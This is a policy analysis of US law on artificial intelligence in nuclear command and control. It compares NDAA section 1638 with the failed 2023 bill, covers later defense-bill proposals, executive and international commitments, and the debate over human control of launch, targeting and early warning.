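Congress wrote a rule on AI and nuclear weapons into the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, shortly before the 2023 bill lapsed. The rule, section 1638, covers more of the nuclear command system than the bill did. But it is only a statement of US policy, with no penalty or spending ban to enforce it.

### The wording of section 1638

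AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces both parts of the section. The first is a non-binding sense of Congress, most of it favorable to AI. Congress sees "opportunities" to use AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, to plan more efficiently and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and to model how the weapons in the stockpile work. It also asks for "particular care" so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

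The second part states the policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It applies this to the way weapons systems function, to the validation of messages from those in command, and to "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions" that the President makes on nuclear use. Validation here presumably means checking that an order is genuine.

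"Positive human actions" appears to mean that a launch goes ahead only if somebody does something. An officer who watched a machine and let it continue would take no positive action. On that reading, the principle excludes an arrangement that the 2023 bill left in doubt, where a person's only power is to stop the system. It also deals better with automatic retaliation. Suppose a President ordered an AI system to fire at approved targets if sensors detected nuclear explosions. The 2023 bill probably missed that case. Under section 1638, the machine would be executing a President's decision with no human action at the time of launch, which is contrary to the principle. (A government lawyer could reply that switching the system on was the human action.)

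The word "execution" also limits the principle. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop both for "informing" the President and for executing the decision, but Congress adopted only the part about execution. A strike that the President ordered because of a false AI warning would therefore comply with the principle, as it would have with the 2023 bill. The policy also applies only to AI, so, like S. 4113, it might not cover a simple trigger wired to sensors.

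Congress wrote "should not" in the policy instead of the binding "shall not". It defined none of the terms, made no official responsible, and required no report or briefing. Some descriptions overstate Section 1638. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* presents it as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in it. The Arms Control Association's *Recommendations for Congressional Priorities on Nuclear Weapons & Arms Control Policy* (2025), a joint letter from 14 organizations and two scholars, told members that Congress had endorsed the full human-in-the-loop policy, including "informing", which is more than the section does.

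### Where the provision came from

Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it had helped develop "key aspects" of the section with the offices of both Armed Services Committees. It said it had led a coalition of former defense officials, former National Security Council staff, AI safety researchers, arms-control experts and civil-society organizations. It also thanked Sara Jacobs and two of the 2023 bill's sponsors, Markey and Lieu, for championing the provision, which is milder than that bill.

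This is Encode's own account, and an advocacy group has an interest in claiming a success. The account doesn't name the coalition's members or mention FLI, so it isn't evidence that FLI took part. That June, FLI had asked Congress for a statutory standard of "meaningful human control" and for separation between nuclear launch systems and the Pentagon's shared sensor network. Section 1638 contains neither, so if FLI did lobby for the section, it got much less than it wanted.

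Encode's vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". Encode also claimed in its announcement that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, but section 1638 cannot ensure that.

### What each text would let a later administration do

| | The 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
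| Status | Never passed | Law since December 2024 |
| Legal form | Funding prohibition | Statement of policy |
| Launch | No launch by an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in executing a President's decision |
| Targeting | Same ban for selecting or engaging nuclear targets | Not mentioned |
| Early warning | Not covered | Named as an opportunity for AI |
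| Communications | Not covered | AI should not compromise the validation of orders |
| Definition of human control | Control of target selection and engagement, and of time, location and manner of use | None |
| Enforcement | Spending would be unlawful | None |

An administration that wanted to automate part of a launch could work around section 1638 fairly easily by buying the system, declaring that the safeguards were intact, and telling Congress nothing. A court would probably not step in, because the section doesn't forbid any specific act or give anyone a right to sue. However, only Congress can repeal the policy, and until it does, an officer who objects to a plan or a senator at a hearing can cite the statute.

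Under the 2023 bill, the same administration would have needed either a repeal or lawyers willing to interpret the bill's definitions so that it did not apply. It could have used the bill's gaps on testing and automatic retaliation. But for a machine that clearly chose its own targets and fired, the only way around the bill would have been to claim that Congress cannot limit the President's command of nuclear forces, and officials would have had to spend money that the law barred them from spending.

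### The acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The act for fiscal 2026 appears to have added nothing to section 1638. It does deal with AI at length, including in a separate subtitle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). One provision that connects AI with nuclear weapons, section 3117, is about research. It lets the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, support national-security AI projects outside the Department of Energy, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*. The agency must recover the full cost and must not let the work interfere with its nuclear mission. In July 2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, listed governments' commitments to human control in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of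 AI and Nuclear War*. The only US legislation he listed was the 2024 policy.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the same 2026 act moved a different nuclear rule into the permanent US Code. Every year since fiscal 2017, Congress had prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. Congress can therefore impose lasting, specific limits on nuclear forces when enough members want them.

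For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed banning the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Liang links this to the measure that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck sought in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted much of the surrounding text from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

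As Liang describes it, the ban would cover automatic retaliation, because it applies to the decision to launch, whoever chose the targets. On that point it improves on the 2023 bill. But it has no rule on targeting. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. AI could draw up the target list and rank the President's options, as long as a person decided to fire.

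The committee's other rules cover autonomous weapons and military AI in general. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. Part of this came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the bill's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The repository would give Congress a record of how the systems behave, which section 1638 does not. Independent testing may be harder to deliver, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for it by two-thirds.

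The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on June 5. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but it lets the Pentagon decide more of the substance. The full House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Senate has been slower. Its committee reported the bill, S. 4784, on June 15, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), but BillTrack50 records the withdrawal of a motion to take it up on July 23. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the act. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the act had "come together" well enough to pass if it could be attached to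 another bill, and that the text of a year-end package might appear that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). In early December, the Senate's launch ban had a committee's approval but was not law, and Section 1638 remained the main statutory rule.

### Executive policy and diplomacy

The Trump administration has so far kept the human-in-the-loop policy, at least on paper, though the sponsors of the 2023 bill had warned that a later administration might abandon it. In its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted by Kimball, the administration pledged to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This wording is nearly the same as the 2022 posture review's, and it is broader than section 1638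 because it includes "informing".

Their worry still has some basis. The State Department's political declaration on military AI originally included the same nuclear commitment, which could be removed without a vote in Congress. Kimball notes that the current version does not include it.

The Pentagon has also loosened its general approach to AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On June 5, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, the source of the 2023 bill's central definition.

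None of these steps was specifically about nuclear weapons, but "any lawful use" makes it more important whether the law bans autonomous launches or only states a policy against them. If the law is the only limit on how the military may use a vendor's model, that limit covers an autonomous launch only if the launch is unlawful. The 2023 bill would have made it unlawful in most cases. Section 1638 says only that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, and it is doubtful whether going against that statement would make a use unlawful.

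The best-known international commitment is the one Biden and Xi Jinping made when they met on November 16, 2024. According to the official accounts that Kimball cites, they agreed that people should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they called for prudence in developing military AI. The two leaders' statement did not define control or include any means of verification. Like the Senate committee's ban, it covered the decision but not the warnings and advice behind it.

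Russia said in May 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022. All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have therefore endorsed a human role in some form. The sponsors of the 2023 bill hoped an American law would prompt such promises, but other countries made them without a binding American law. There is still no account of how the promises work in practice, and Kimball complains that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks about it.

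On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of any NC3 system that includes AI. It also urged them to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is a recommendation, so no government has to comply. Publishing how human control works would go beyond what section 1638 requires of the Pentagon.

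### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Strategic Command describes AI mainly as a way to handle information. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". His aims included combining nuclear and conventional operations more effectively and sharing data faster with allies, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. He also wanted research into the unexpected behavior and chains of failures that AI could introduce.

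In March 2026, Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". His testimony does not show how much AI is in NC3 itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and decision-support tools may follow.

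Section 1638 permits all these uses if they leave the safeguards intact. The 2023 bill would also have permitted them, as long as people still chose the targets and ordered the launch. The remaining disagreement is mostly about AI that informs or advises.

### Whether the law should go further

Kimball argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "clearly insufficient", and that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate". Kimball wants governments to physically disconnect AI warning software from launch authority, so that a false alarm could not lead to a launch without a person. Kimball would also keep AI out of choosing targets, both in war plans and in "adaptive" targeting, where software devises new strike options during a war. Another concern is that if nuclear and conventional command systems were combined, as Cotton aims to do, an enemy cyberattack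 on conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

In their January 2025 letter, the Arms Control Association and the other signatories made the more modest request that Congress press the Pentagon to explain how it puts section 1638 into practice, including any "firebreaks" against AI failures. John Tierney of the Council for a Livable World, an early supporter of the 2023 bill, signed the letter, but FLI did not.

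The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a common method for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 before the military relies on it. Testers would measure how often a model confidently produces false information, simulate attacks on it, and watch how operators use the software when tired, distracted or under pressure. The method addresses automation bias, which a rule about who orders the launch does not. Much of the method would need no new statute, but a statute would make it harder for a later administration to stop the testing.

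The case against rigid limits is that software that processes satellite, radar and intelligence data faster could give leaders more time to decide, as the memo acknowledges. As a hypothetical example, if a law required a person to approve each of five steps between the sensors and the President, and each approval took a minute, a President with 15 minutes to decide would lose five of them. Slow or fragile communications are also dangerous, because leaders who doubt that an order will get through later have a reason to launch early. Congress accepted some of this reasoning when it named early warning and communications as opportunities in section 1638.

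Kimball replies that speed can weaken oversight because it leaves people less chance to check the plans behind a decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has also warned that using AI to merge many sources of data "may create false confidence" among leaders. Faster software helps the President only if the minutes it saves are spent on checking and deliberation.

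The argument about time is a good one against broad restrictions on sensors and message handling, but a weak one against a ban on letting AI make the launch decision, because that ban would not slow the warning. Separating warning software from launch authority would not slow it either, and the President already stands between the two. Targeting is harder to judge. Planners can choose most nuclear targets years ahead without AI, but an unexpected attack might call for new options within minutes, when people would have the least time to check what the software proposed.
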